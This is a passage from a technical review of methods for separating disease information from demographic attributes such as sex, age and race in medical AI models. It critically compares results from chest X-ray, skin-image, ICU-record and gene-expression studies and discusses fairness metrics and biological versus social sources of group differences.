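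Comparing more groups makes the problem worse. *FairLLaVA* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning models that interpret medical images, notes that the gap between the best and worst groups is inherently noisy because it depends on two extremes. If five groups each had 20 ill patients and a true detection rate of 80%, the measured gap would average about 20 percentage points, even though the true gap is zero.

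Noise also affects the choice of settings. Suppose all 125 versions of a three-part model detect 80% of ill patients in the larger group and 60% in the smaller one. If the measurement errors were independent, about four versions would appear to have a gap below 2 points. Errors on the same patients are correlated, so the number could be higher or lower, but selecting the smallest gap still favours versions whose gap looks small by chance. A fresh test set would reveal the error, if the study had enough patients to set one aside.

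The same shortage limits probes. In this study, a probe for leakage among ill patients would have only 100 people for training and testing, 20 of them from the smaller group, so failing to find leakage would be very weak evidence that there is none.

### Few labels for the protected attribute

Some datasets have many patients but few labels for the protected attribute. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Semi-FairVAE* that a strong adversary is hard to train with so few labels, so the encoder may leave protected information in the code. Their method uses two models to infer the missing labels and a VAE to learn from the unlabelled data. It also trains the "bias-free" model so that the labels inferred from it are as uncertain as possible. They report good fairness on two datasets with limited labels. A three-part split has the same weakness as plain removal, because its protected latent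 and its adversary for A both depend on labels for the protected attribute.

*FairNet* (Zhou, Liu and Jiang, 2025) corrects the model only for people who seem to need it. A small detector predicts from the model's internal features whether someone belongs to the minority group. If the detector's score is high enough, FairNet applies a small adjustment to the model's weights. Training moves the features of minority examples towards the average for majority examples with the same target label, and away from examples with other labels.

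They tested this on CelebA, with "male" as the target and blond hair as the protected attribute. All 162,688 training images had target labels, but the number that also had blond-hair labels varied.

| Images with protected labels | Worst-group accuracy | Equalized odds gap (points) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 77.7% | 10.2 | 95.7% |
| 163 | 81.9% | 7.3 | 95.7% |
| 1,627 | 84.7% | 6.5 | 95.7% |
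| 16,269 | 85.5% | 6.4 | 95.8% |
| 162,688 | 86.0% | 5.9 | 95.9% |

With only 163 protected labels, FairNet improved worst-group accuracy about half as much as it did with all of them. However, a version with no protected labels, which treated people with unusual features as the minority group, did just as well, with a worst-group accuracy of 81.9% and a gap of 7.5 points. The first 163 labels therefore added almost nothing to what the model could infer without them, while the next 1,500 or so were more useful. Zhou and colleagues didn't split the latent space, and results from a dataset this large are weak evidence about training with few patients.

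Researchers can also predict the missing labels. *FairLLaVA* tests existing predictors on chest X-rays from hospitals outside their training data. The predictors identified sex with an AUC of 0.95 on one dataset and 0.98 on another, and their age estimates were off by about 6 or 7 years on average.

Predicted group labels can make a model look fairer than it is, especially when one group is small. If a predictor is right for 90% of each group in the 1,000-patient study, it assigns 260 patients to the smaller group, 80 of whom actually belong to the larger one. A true gap of 20 points in detection rates would then appear as a gap of only about 13, assuming the predictor's mistakes are unrelated to the disease or to the classifier's errors. Estimating how often the predictor is wrong still requires a modest set of true labels.

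Another option is to use no protected labels. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020) describes models trained on pairs of related images. A lower training loss helped to identify codes that led to fairer classifiers. But the paper assumes that the protected attribute is independent of the target, which rules out the overlap that a shared latent is meant to capture.

Neither these studies nor the cardiac experiments compare a three-part split with plain removal as the training set shrinks. A controlled comparison would train both methods on the same subsets, tune them equally and repeat the runs, with a test set large enough to measure results for each group. The three-part split's extra requirements are a reason to expect it to do worse on small datasets, but these experiments don't establish that it does.

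### Keeping information out instead of removing it

Some of the difficulty comes from starting with a randomly initialized encoder, which passes information about every attribute into every part of the code. Training then has to remove what doesn't belong. Piran, Cohen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Disentanglement of single-cell data with biolord* that preventing a code from gaining unwanted information is easier than removing it later. Codes that start as random numbers contain no information about the input that training would have to remove.

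The biolord method adapts LORD, an image model that Gabbay and Hoshen (2019) tested on pictures of cars from different angles in *Demystifying Inter-Class Disentanglement*. LORD learns its latent codes directly, a technique called latent optimization.

1. The program creates one code for each car model, which all pictures of that model share. This code can't record the angle of any particular picture.
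2. It also gives each picture its own code, starting from random numbers.
3. A generator rebuilds each picture from the two codes, and the program adjusts the generator and the codes together. It adds noise to the individual codes and penalizes large values, which makes it expensive to store information there. The shared code already identifies the car model, so repeating that information in the individual code would bring little benefit.
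4. Two encoders then learn to predict the finished codes from the pictures, so that the method also works on new pictures.

Gabbay and Hoshen tested whether a classifier could identify the car model from the individual codes, which should contain only the angle. It succeeded 92% of the time with encoders from the start, 22% when only the individual codes came from an encoder, and less than 1% with full latent optimization, about the same as guessing. This strongly supports the argument, at least on these data. The first stage took about twice as many iterations.

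The technique does not use adversarial training, which could be an advantage when there are few examples. But the car pictures suit it unusually well. Every car model appears from the same 96 angles, so model and angle are independent and can be separated perfectly. The encoders in the last step also have to generalize from the training examples, which is harder when there are few.

Biolord applies the same idea to measurements of gene activity in individual cells, and another version fills in missing labels with a classifier. Piran and colleagues predicted how cells would respond to new drugs. Their r² score, which measures how closely predictions match the data, fell from 0.76 to 0.63 when they used only 10% of the data. The full dataset has about 650,000 cells, so even the reduced one was large by medical standards. The researchers didn't measure fairness, and they acknowledge that the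 right result is unclear when attributes are correlated, as disease and sex are in the clinic.

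## Separating disease from demographic information in medical data

Most medical models that try to separate disease from demographic information have one or two parts. Xu and colleagues reviewed 63 studies of fairness in medical imaging and classified five as disentanglement methods, four of them for brain MRI. None of the newer models described below has a shared latent. STEER, AGEDR and a chest X-ray model from October 2026 have one part for the target and another for protected or other labelled attributes. *Toward Robust Medical Fairness* (2025) tests DualFairVL, which also has two branches, on eight datasets of eye, chest and skin images. Stride-Net and a model for skin images keep a single code and try to remove demographic information from it. The results from these newer models show how well simpler methods work on patients' data, but they can't show whether a shared latent helps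 in medicine.

### Intensive care records

Liao and Voldman (2024), in *Learning and diSentangling patient static information from time-series Electronic hEalth Records (STEER)*, first measured how well a patient's sex, age and race can be recovered from hospital records. They trained models on 108 variables that change during a stay in intensive care, such as heart rate and blood test results. The models predicted either death in hospital or the SOFA score, which rates organ failure from 0 to 24. None of the models received the patient's sex, age or race, but new classifiers could recover all three from the models' hidden layers. The best AUCs were 0.851 for sex, 0.869 for being over or under 67, and 0.810 for being Black or White. On records from other US hospitals, the same classifiers recovered sex with an AUC of 0.65 to 0.73 without retraining.

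Giving the SOFA model 18 extra variables, including sex, age, race and chronic illnesses, did not reduce its error. Liao and Voldman take this as a sign that the records already contain that information. The error would also not fall if the extra variables were weak predictors of future organ failure, in which case removing them should reduce accuracy only slightly.

STEER adapts FFVAE to time series. For each hour of a stay, the encoder produces a protected latent z_p, with one coordinate per protected attribute, and a larger target latent z_t. FFVAE learns its representation without a target label, but STEER adds a fourth term to the objective, the error in predicting the SOFA score from z_t. The weight θ sets the priority of this term relative to reconstruction, total correlation and predicting the protected attribute from z_p.

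The main test was to predict the score 24 hours ahead, using about 18,300 stays by patients with sepsis. Each column below is a different setting. The "rescaled" version divides the VAE terms by the length of the stay.

| | θ = 1 | θ = 5 | θ = 10 | θ = 5, rescaled | No separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex: error in SOFA score | 1.91 | 1.78 | 1.73 | 1.75 | 1.69 |
| Sex: AUC from z_p | 0.828 | 0.808 | 0.806 | 0.817 | 0.857 |
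| Age: error in SOFA score | 1.91 | 1.74 | 1.87 | 1.73 | 1.69 |
| Age: AUC from z_p | 0.837 | 0.826 | 0.834 | 0.841 | 0.876 |
| Race: error in SOFA score | 1.91 | 1.75 | 1.76 | 1.76 | 1.69 |
| Race: AUC from z_p | 0.723 | 0.716 | 0.683 | 0.755 | 0.833 |

The figures in the last column come from models trained for a single aim. At the best settings, separating one attribute adds only 0.04 to 0.06 points to the error, about the half-width of each 95% confidence interval. For age, the error rises again, to 1.87, at θ = 10, so training was probably somewhat unstable.

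Separating all three attributes at once was much harder. The error was 1.90 at the lowest weight on predicting the attributes, and 2.91 at the highest. From the published distribution of scores, we estimate that always predicting the average would give an error of a little over 3. At the highest weight, z_t had therefore lost most of its information about organ failure.

The AUCs in the table show that the protected latent contains the protected attribute, but not that z_t lacks it. An encoder that put the patient's sex in both latents would score just as well. The total correlation penalty should discourage this, but the main results don't include a probe of z_t for the protected attribute, error rates by group, or a comparison with plain removal. The protected latent predicts race less accurately than the original records do (0.755 against 0.833), so the encoder either lost some racial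 information or put it in z_t. The experiment shows that z_t can still predict organ failure, but it doesn't test whether those predictions are fairer.

### Cough recordings

*Disentangling Representation using Attributes-based Gaussian Estimation for Medical Sound Diagnosis* (Zhao, 2026) presents AGEDR, a VAE-based model that predicts from the sound of a cough whether someone has COVID-19. The model's latent code has two parts. One holds two labelled attributes, the type of cough and its severity, and the other holds everything else. A small network maps each attribute label to a Gaussian distribution, and training makes the matching block of the code follow that distribution. Training also penalizes mutual information between the two parts.

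Zhao used 720 recordings from a crowdsourced collection and cut them into 2,850 segments. With both parts of the code, a neural network classifier reached an AUC of 95.5% and detected 99.0% of the positive segments. Removing the attribute part lowered the AUC to 84.0% and the detection rate to 75.9%. But the removed attributes, cough type and severity, describe the symptom rather than demographics, so a doctor would normally want the classifier to use them. The scores may also be too high, because Zhao doesn't say whether segments of one recording could appear in both the training and validation data.

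The evidence for fairness is a two-dimensional plot of the codes in which neither attribute forms visible clusters. The absence of clusters is not evidence that the information is gone, because the plotted codes include the attribute part, which is meant to record those attributes. Zhao also reports that a clustering program recovered both attributes from their latents with 99.2% accuracy.

### A two-part model for chest X-rays

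*Representation Disentanglement for Fair Chest X-Ray Diagnosis* (Sun, Li and Sun, 2026) probes the target latent. Its model has one image encoder followed by two small networks, or heads. One head produces a target latent of 128 numbers for disease, and the other produces a protected latent for age, sex and ethnicity. The model has no decoder, so training does not require it to keep information that doesn't help predict either set of labels. The method discards the protected head after training.

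Two decorrelation losses keep the latents apart.

1. The feature-level loss first removes the effect of the diagnosis. Among the ill patients in a batch, the program subtracts their average code from each patient's code, and it does the same among the healthy patients. It then penalizes any covariance that remains between a coordinate of z_t and a coordinate of z_p.
2. The relation-level loss compares distances. The program measures how far apart every two patients are in z_t and in z_p. If patients who are far apart in one latent also tend to be far apart in the other, the loss is positive. This can detect dependence that covariance misses.

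The first loss suits equalized odds because it doesn't penalize a z_t that records only the diagnosis. The second loss compares all patients in a batch, regardless of diagnosis. In the 80/20 clinic, it would penalize even a perfect separation of disease from sex, because ill patients are mostly women and healthy patients are mostly men.

The alignment step then moves the target latents of patients with the same diagnosis closer together and those of patients with different diagnoses further apart. Treating all ill patients alike could erase differences between forms of a disease, which CoDID was designed to avoid. The program therefore learns three prototypes, or typical patterns, for each diagnosis, and pulls two patients' latents together more strongly if they resemble the same prototype.

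The weight of each pair also depends on the patients' demographics. If two patients have the same diagnosis, their pair counts twice as much when they differ in age group, sex and ethnicity as when they match on all three. If their diagnoses differ, the weight is 1 when their demographics match and 0.14 when all three attributes differ. The model therefore gains little from using sex to tell ill patients from healthy ones. FSCL+ uses a stricter version of this rule.

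Sun and colleagues trained and tested the model on CheXpert, a large public collection of chest X-rays. The test set had 34,809 images, divided into eight groups by age, sex and ethnicity. The table shows averages over four labels: an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung and "No Finding". The GroupDRO method trains on the group with the highest loss.

| Method | AUC | Equalized odds gap (points) | AUC gap (points) | Accuracy of a probe for sex |
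|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 83.8% | 15.4 | 6.0 | 86.2% |
| Resampling | 83.1% | 14.3 | 5.8 | 85.8% |
| GroupDRO | 82.1% | 12.4 | 5.4 | 85.6% |
| Gradient reversal | 81.8% | 15.7 | 5.6 | 86.0% |
| Two-part model | 83.4% | 10.9 | 5.0 | 82.5% |

The two-part model has the smallest gaps and loses little accuracy. Gradient reversal, the plain removal baseline, lowered the AUC by two points without narrowing the equalized odds gap. But it left sex almost as easy to recover as ordinary training did, so the adversary had removed very little. The comparison is therefore a weak test of what plain removal can do, especially since Sun and colleagues describe the settings of their own model but not how they tuned the adversary.

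Sun and colleagues' own model removed only a little more demographic information. The probe still identified sex 82.5% of the time, and its accuracy fell by about three points for age and for ethnicity. They emphasize a new measure, which compares the pattern of similarities between patients in z_t with the pattern in a model trained to recognize demographics. The match between the two patterns fell by 59%. The two results are compatible because the new measure depends mostly on large differences between codes, while a probe can use small ones, so the probe is the better test for leakage.

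The losses worked better together than separately. With two heads and no further losses, the equalized odds gap was 16.7 points. Decorrelation reduced it to 14.3, alignment alone increased it to 17.7, and the full model reduced it to 10.9. The paper doesn't give the variation between training runs, so it is hard to say how stable this pattern is. It also doesn't give each group's error rates, which would show whether the gap narrowed because some groups did worse. The average of the true positive and true negative rates fell by one point.

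### Skin images

In dermatology, a lesion's colour is evidence of both the disease and the patient's skin type. Du, Hers and colleagues (2022) point out in *FairDisCo* that removing skin type from a representation can therefore also remove evidence about the disease. A shared latent is meant to solve this problem, but their method has neither a shared nor a protected latent. It is also unrelated to the general FairDisCo method described earlier.

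The dermatology model has a single latent code and adds two losses to ordinary training. The first, a confusion loss, works much like the entropy loss of Sarhan and colleagues, with skin type as the protected attribute. The second, a contrastive loss, brings the codes of images with the same diagnosis together and separates those with different diagnoses, regardless of skin type. It is meant to preserve evidence about disease that the confusion loss might remove.

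Du and colleagues measure fairness with a score called EOM. For each diagnosis, they divide the lowest detection rate of any group by the highest, then average these ratios over the diagnoses. A score of 100% means that all groups have equal detection rates for each diagnosis. In the first clinic example, the classifier detected 60% of ill men and 80% of ill women, a ratio of 0.75, and cleared 90% of healthy men and 80% of healthy women, a ratio of 0.89. Its EOM would be 82%.

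The method was tested on two datasets. Fitzpatrick17k has about 16,000 images with labels for six skin types, and Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI) has 656 images in three groups of skin types.

| Method | Fitzpatrick17k: accuracy | Fitzpatrick17k: EOM | DDI: accuracy | DDI: EOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.1% | 67.9% | 82.6% | 80.4% |
| Resampling | 85.5% | 67.6% | 82.6% | 93.0% |
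| Confusion loss only | 85.6% | 74.5% | 82.6% | 90.5% |
| Both losses | 85.8% | 75.6% | 83.3% | 83.5% |

The confusion loss alone, a form of plain removal, accounts for most of the improvement on Fitzpatrick17k. It didn't reduce accuracy, so it removed little useful information that the contrastive loss could have protected. On DDI, the contrastive loss made EOM worse, and simple resampling had the best score.

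These differences may be mostly noise. The DDI test set has 132 images, so the increase in accuracy from 82.6% to 83.3% amounts to one more correctly classified image. The Fitzpatrick17k test set is much larger, but Du and colleagues note that it includes only 7 malignant and 11 benign images of the darkest skin type. Classifying one more of those 7 malignant images correctly could change the EOM by about 5 points, and the whole improvement over ordinary training is 7.7 points.

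The method was also less reliable for skin types missing from the training data. When Du and colleagues trained on the two lightest types and tested on the other four, the full model's EOM was 62.1%, compared with 69.1% for ordinary training. When they trained on the two darkest types instead, it was 83.7%, compared with 79.3%.

### Stride-Net

Rashid, Imam and colleagues (2026) designed *Stride-Net* for chest X-rays. It also keeps a single code, but its main idea is to discard parts of the image instead of parts of the code, on the grounds that signs of disease are usually local while demographic signs are spread over the whole image.

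1. A vision transformer, a standard image network, divides the X-ray into patches and computes a code for each.
2. A language model trained on medical text converts the name of each disease label into a code of the same length.
3. A learned mask scores how well each patch matches each label and keeps only the best matches. The disease classifier receives only these patches.
4. An alignment loss moves the codes of the patches closer to those of their labels. It uses optimal transport, which measures the cost of turning one set of points into another, and has an extra term for consistency across demographic groups.
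5. An adversary with gradient reversal tries to predict the protected attribute from the selected patches.

The objective also includes a second classifier, trained in the ordinary way to predict the protected attribute. Unless the program stops this classifier's gradient before it reaches the encoder, the gradient will push the encoder to keep the information that the adversary is supposed to remove.

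Rashid and colleagues tested Stride-Net on the "No Finding" label in CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, another large collection of chest X-rays. Their main table compares it with an ordinary ResNet-18. A separate experiment starts from ViT-B, the transformer that Stride-Net uses. Together, these results show how much of the improvement comes from changing the network.

| Groups and method | MIMIC-CXR: accuracy | MIMIC-CXR: EOM | CheXpert: accuracy | CheXpert: EOM |
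|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race, ResNet-18 | 78.0% | 68.0% | 89.8% | 48.0% |
| Race, ViT-B | 77.2% | 76.7% | 85.3% | 75.1% |
| Race, Stride-Net | 80.5% | 87.0% | 90.3% or 87.5% | 80.3% |
| Race and gender, ResNet-18 | 78.9% | 68.5% | 90.0% | 46.0% |
| Race and gender, ViT-B | 78.0% | 37.7% | 88.9% | 43.3% |
| Race and gender, Stride-Net | 80.6% | 70.5% | 90.9% | 46.6% |

For race, the transformer alone accounts for almost half of the improvement in EOM on MIMIC-CXR and more than four-fifths of it on CheXpert. The paper gives two accuracies for Stride-Net on CheXpert, and if the lower one is right, the model is less accurate than the ordinary ResNet-18. For combinations of race and gender, Stride-Net is barely fairer than the ResNet-18, though it is much fairer than ViT-B on MIMIC-CXR.

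Across racial groups, detection rates were more equal with Stride-Net than with ViT-B, but overall accuracy was slightly less equal. The ratio of the lowest group's accuracy to the highest group's fell from 94.3% with ViT-B to 92.2% with Stride-Net on MIMIC-CXR, and from 93.8% to 92.7% on CheXpert.

Rashid and colleagues compare Stride-Net with plain adversarial training only in a plot, where Stride-Net has the better combination of accuracy and EOM. They generally kept the same settings across datasets and model versions, which makes training comparable but can disadvantage a baseline that needs different settings. They did not train a probe to predict race from the selected patches, so it is unclear whether the mask and the adversary removed racial information or made the classifier fairer in some other way.

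### Changing race in an X-ray

The strongest evidence of removing demographic information comes from *AI alignment in medical imaging* (Ma, Quinzan and colleagues, 2026; a different team from the one behind CAD-VAE), which presents a tool for checking existing classifiers and doesn't train a fair one. The tool generates versions of an X-ray as if the patient had reported a different race, then tests whether the diagnosis changes.

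An encoder converts the X-ray into a latent code. A second network moves the code a fixed distance in a direction that depends on the image. This network is trained to pick directions that minimize an estimate of the mutual information between the new code and race. A diffusion model, which creates images by gradually removing noise, then generates an X-ray from the new code and a chosen race label. Race is therefore supplied separately, as in a two-part model whose protected part is just the race label.

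Ma, Quinzan and colleagues froze the encoder and trained new probes to predict whether a patient was White, Black or Asian, using 3,000 images from each dataset.

| Dataset and probe | AUC before transformation | AUC after transformation |
|---|---|---|
| CheXpert, linear | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| CheXpert, neural network | 0.89 | 0.52 |
| MIMIC-CXR, linear | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| MIMIC-CXR, neural network | 0.82 | 0.55 |

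This is a much larger reduction than in the two-part X-ray model, and the same kinds of probe detected race easily before the transformation. But the probes were small and were trained on only 2,400 images each, so they may have missed some information about race.

The generated images were convincing too. One classifier distinguished real X-rays of White and Black patients with an AUC of 0.98, but its AUC fell to 0.56 when converted images of one group replaced the real images of the other. The researchers didn't retrain that classifier, but in another test they trained new classifiers to tell real images from generated ones. These reached 0.51 or 0.52 when the race label stayed the same and 0.54 to 0.58 when it changed, so they could detect at most a faint trace of the conversion.

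However, the study doesn't probe the codes for disease. Its image quality measures cover realism and apparent race, so they don't show whether a patient's signs of disease survived the transformation. No loss term protects features that indicate both race and disease, so an encoder could pass every test for race and still discard shared information that matters for diagnosis.

The same uncertainty affects the tool's main use, which is flagging biased classifiers. On synthetic data with known answers, it flagged 96.1% of biased classifiers, but also 22.0% of those that were nearly or completely unbiased. On the two X-ray datasets, it flagged about 96% of the biased classifiers and 15% of the least biased ones. But nobody knows the true counterfactual for a real patient, so the researchers used the model's own race-free codes to decide which classifiers were biased. If those codes are wrong,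 both the tool and the standard for judging it are wrong in related ways. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that this standard is only a proxy.

### Comparisons with ordinary training

Most of these papers compare a new method with baselines that the method's own designers trained. *MEDFAIR* (Zong, Yang and Hospedales, 2022) is a broader comparison of 11 algorithms on ten medical imaging datasets. One algorithm is ordinary training, which minimizes average error without considering protected attributes. The other ten include resampling, GroupDRO, three adversarial or information-removing methods, and the orthogonal two-part model of Sarhan and colleagues. None of the 11 has a shared latent subspace.

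They trained more than 7,000 models, using the same type of encoder and the same rule for selecting the final version of each method. For every dataset and protected attribute, they ranked the methods by overall AUC, the AUC of the worst-off group and the gap between groups. They then tested whether the average ranks differed by more than chance would explain.

No method did significantly better than ordinary training on any of the three measures. The same was true on images from another source. SWAD, which averages the network's weights over part of training and doesn't use protected attributes, ranked first for overall and worst-group AUC, but its advantage wasn't significant. Xu and colleagues mention that another benchmark, CXR-Fairness, had similar results.

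This is good evidence that none of the methods is reliably better across medical images. It is weaker evidence that they all work equally well, because the test can miss moderate differences. With 11 methods and 20 combinations of dataset and protected attribute, two average ranks must differ by about 3.4 places to count as significant. Nine of those combinations come from datasets with fewer than 600 images, where chance has a large effect on the ranking. Zong and colleagues suggest that the results may also be inconsistent because a method could help with one source of bias, such as a spurious correlation, but not with others, such as wrong labels.

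MEDFAIR also measures gaps in AUC, which depend on how well a model ranks patients within each group, while equalized odds depends on the cut-off too. The two-part model of Sun and colleagues reduced the equalized odds gap by 4.5 points but the AUC gap by only 0.9, so MEDFAIR might not show most of the model's benefit.

A newer benchmark, *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026), concentrates on tuning. It covers medical and other images and, for each method and dataset, searches separately over the optimizer, the learning rate, the penalty on large weights and the method's own settings. The experiments took more than 10,000 hours on A100 processors. The study also examines which training choices most affect the fairness of ordinary models, because practitioners usually tune an existing model instead of testing many fairness methods. *FairMedFM*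 (2024) provides tools for similarly comparing 20 large pretrained models on 17 medical datasets, with three mitigation methods for classification and three for segmentation.

The choice of which trained model to keep can matter more than the fairness method. Zong and colleagues trained ordinary models with many settings and compared ways of choosing among them. One way was to pick the model with the highest overall AUC. Another was to consider only models for which no group could do better without another doing worse, then pick the one with the best result for the worst-off group. The second way significantly improved the worst-off group's AUC without significantly reducing overall AUC. A two-part or three-part model therefore needs to beat an ordinary model chosen in the second way, not just one chosen for overall AUC.

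## When the protected attribute carries medical information

Medicine is a hard case for fair representations because sex and age often carry medical information. Asthma is more common in boys during childhood but affects women more often and more severely after puberty. In *Fairness-aware supervised hierarchical contrastive semantic learning for sexual dimorphism analysis*, Ko, Parsa and colleagues (2026) take this as a sign that sex hormones interact with the immune system. A model that ignored sex and age would lose this information. But a similar pattern can appear in a dataset because one group sees doctors less often or doctors miss its illnesses more often, and a model should not repeat those errors.

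### Biological and social sources of the same correlation

*No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023) describes three ways groups can differ in a medical dataset. For each, it gives an example that a model should learn from and one that it should not.

| What differs between groups | Legitimate source | Unfair source |
|---|---|---|
| How common the disease is | Alzheimer's disease becomes more common with age | Patients of some races have less access to dermatology clinics, which distorts disease rates in the clinics' records |
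| How the disease appears | Breast cancer looks different in men and women because breast density differs | Some regions refer patients for ultrasound at a different stage of the disease |
| How doctors or programs label it | Doctors consider age when deciding between osteoporosis and similar diseases | A language model extracts diagnoses from English reports more accurately than from Spanish ones |

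The two sources in each row can produce identical data. In the clinic where 40% of women and 20% of men have osteoporosis, suppose an ambiguous X-ray is twice as likely to come from an ill patient as from a healthy one. By Bayes' rule, a woman with this X-ray has a 57% chance of being ill and a man has a 33% chance. If the difference in rates is biological, both figures are right. But suppose 40% of men in the wider population are ill too, and fewer of them come to the clinic. Of every 100 men, all 60 healthy ones come but only 15 of the 40 ill ones do. The rate among men in the records would still be 20%. If the hospital used the model to screen everyone, a man with this X-ray would get a risk score of 33% when his true risk was 57%.

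The appearance of a disease can be just as ambiguous. Suppose tumours average 2 cm in scans from one region and 3 cm in scans from another. If patients in the second region have a faster-growing form of the disease, it is correct for a model to associate that region with larger tumours. If they just wait longer for a scan, the same association may cause the model to miss smaller tumours once waiting times get shorter.

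Suppose the X-rays of 40 women and 40 men show the same sign of thin bones. All the women but only 20 of the men have a recorded diagnosis of osteoporosis. The sign may often be harmless in men, or doctors may think of osteoporosis as a women's disease and have tested only half of the men. A model fitted to these diagnoses as labels gives men with the sign a 50% risk, which is correct in the first case and far too low in the second.

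Every loss function described so far depends only on the inputs, the recorded diagnoses and the protected labels. These are the same under either explanation, so training produces the same model. Several sources of bias can also be present at once. *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* (Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker, 2022) discusses data in which most patients are White, age and disease rates differ between groups, and doctors may underdiagnose some groups. It argues that without knowing how a dataset is biased, it is hard even to tell whether a model is biased.

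Information about how images were made can help narrow down why a protected attribute is predictable from them. Avci, Achara and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Sources of Demographic Predictability in Brain MRI*, separated each scan into an image of the anatomy and a code for its contrast, which depends on the scanner and its settings. On three datasets combined, a classifier identified sex with 96% balanced accuracy from either the full scans or the anatomy, and with 78% from the contrast code. When they trained on one dataset and tested on another, the contrast code gave 50–59% in five of six cases, while anatomy gave 61–89% across all six. Most of the information about sex therefore came from anatomy, and the part from contrast was mostly specific to each site. These results don't settle what a model should keep, because an anatomical difference can have a social cause, such as years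 of untreated high blood pressure.

### FairHICON: separate encoders for men and women

Ko and colleagues designed FairHICON to preserve sex differences instead of removing them. It predicts cancer survival or asthma from the activity of about 4,500 to 4,800 genes. One encoder processes every patient's data, a second processes only men's and a third only women's. The first layer of each encoder groups genes into known biological pathways, so researchers can trace a prediction back to a pathway.

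1. The program computes two codes for each patient, one from the common encoder and one from the encoder for the patient's sex.
2. The first level of a contrastive loss moves codes with the same clinical outcome closer together and separates codes with different outcomes, regardless of sex or encoder. It averages over groups so that the larger groups don't dominate. Training uses only this level for the first 500 passes through the data.
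3. The program then phases in the second level over another 500 passes. Within each outcome, this level separates the codes into clusters by sex and encoder. It pushes harder against a code from another cluster if that code is closer to the patient's than the centre of the patient's own cluster is.
4. The program freezes the encoders, joins each patient's two codes and trains a classifier on the result. Making a prediction therefore requires the patient's sex.

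The table compares FairHICON with the best of three other methods on each measure, averaged over ten runs.

| Dataset | Men / women | AUC, FairHICON | AUC, best other | AUC for men / women, FairHICON | Equalized odds gap, FairHICON (points) | Equalized odds gap, best other (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain glioma | 141 / 105 | 0.892 | 0.858 | 0.940 / 0.807 | 18.8 | 20.6 |
| Liver cancer | 129 / 68 | 0.722 | 0.662 | 0.762 / 0.636 | 17.5 | 15.6 |
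| Lung cancer | 128 / 144 | 0.638 | 0.624 | 0.644 / 0.628 | 11.6 | 7.7 |
| Asthma | 206 / 330 | 0.734 | 0.698 | 0.735 / 0.734 | 6.6 | 6.9 |

FairHICON has the highest overall AUC on all four datasets, but the smallest equalized odds gap on only two and the smallest demographic parity gap on only one, asthma. The evidence for better accuracy is stronger than the evidence for better fairness. The samples are also tiny. Each liver cancer test set has about 14 women, and the AUC for women has a standard deviation of 0.14 across runs.

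Ko and colleagues also compared FairHICON with separate networks for each sex. For women with liver cancer, they report an AUC of 0.722 for FairHICON and 0.521 for the separate network. In their main results, however, 0.722 is the AUC for both sexes combined, and the AUC for women is 0.636. Using 0.636 would reduce FairHICON's advantage from 20 points to about 12.

### Two meanings of "common"

The common encoder in FairHICON is designed to find signals that predict the outcome in both sexes, whereas the shared latent z_m contains information that predicts both the disease and the patient's sex. For example, cell cycle activity was among the strongest common signals for glioma. If it has the same distribution in men and women, it doesn't help predict a patient's sex and belongs in the target latent z_t. Bone density in the osteoporosis example helps predict both disease and sex, so it belongs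 in z_m.

The sex-specific encoders don't correspond to z_m either. One signalling pathway, CX3CR1, separated women with glioma into high-risk and low-risk groups but had no detectable effect in men. If the pathway is equally active in both sexes, it can't reveal a patient's sex, so plain removal of sex information wouldn't need to discard it. But a classifier would also need the patient's sex to use the pathway correctly. The biological claim is tentative because direct tests for different effects in men and women were not significant after correction for multiple testing.

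A logistic regression probe predicted sex from the common codes with AUCs of 0.53 to 0.61, so the codes contain little information about sex that a linear classifier can use. The published formula for the second level of the loss would separate men's common codes from women's, but the paper describes six clusters, which implies a single common cluster per outcome. The final classifier also receives a code from a sex-specific encoder, so the probe doesn't test whether the classifier's predictions are fair.

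### FairREAD: removing demographic information and returning it

In *FairREAD*, Gao, Hao and Zhou (2024) try to remove demographic information from the latent code of a chest X-ray, then give the classifier the patient's recorded sex, age group and race.

1. The program trains one network to predict the demographic attributes from the X-ray. It then trains a disease encoder, with penalties on correlation and overlap between its codes and the first network's.
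2. A small network converts the recorded attributes into scaling factors and offsets. The program applies these to a compressed version of the disease code, expands the result and multiplies it by the original code. A feature can then count for more in older patients than in younger ones.
3. While the rest of the model trains, an adversary tries to predict the attributes from the disease code before rescaling. This discourages the encoder from relearning them.
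4. The program chooses a separate cut-off for each demographic group, so that the true positive and true negative rates within that group are as close as possible.

The experiments covered four diseases in CheXpert, using data subsampled to widen the differences in disease rates between groups. All methods used group-specific cut-offs. FCRO applies the same orthogonality penalties but doesn't return any of the information they remove. FairAdaBN gives each group its own normalization layers and doesn't try to remove demographic information.

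| Method | AUC | Accuracy | Equalized odds gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.819 | 74.4% | 16.8 |
| FCRO (removal) | 0.788 | 78.2% | 16.2 |
| Learning Not to Learn (removal) | 0.791 | 69.2% | 15.4 |
| FairAdaBN | 0.826 | 71.6% | 14.1 |
| FairREAD | 0.839 | 73.6% | 12.9 |

FairREAD's AUC is about 5 points higher than FCRO's and its equalized odds gap is 3.3 points smaller, though its accuracy is lower. The experiment doesn't include an ordinary encoder that also receives the demographic attributes. FairAdaBN beats both removal methods on AUC and equalized odds without removing anything, so access to the attributes may explain much of FairREAD's advantage. The cut-offs matter even more, since the same trained FairREAD model had an equalized odds gap of 37.7 points with the standard cut-off of 0.5.

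On X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, FairREAD had the highest AUC and the smallest equalized odds gap for fluid around the lungs. For an enlarged heart, FCRO had a slightly higher AUC than FairREAD (0.798 against 0.790), and Learning Not to Learn had a smaller gap (35.9 points against 37.8).

FD-VAE re-encodes its shared latent to try to recover evidence from the image, such as sex-adjusted bone density. FairREAD instead returns three yes/no labels. These labels can't restore image details that the encoder has discarded, so they can only change how the classifier uses the remaining details.

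That can still be a large improvement. In the 80/20 clinic, a classifier given both the patient's sex and the three-value code can diagnose everyone correctly, but the parity gap returns to 60 points. A perfectly cleaned shared latent would leave no gap but limit accuracy to 70%. FairREAD therefore suits equalized odds better than demographic parity.

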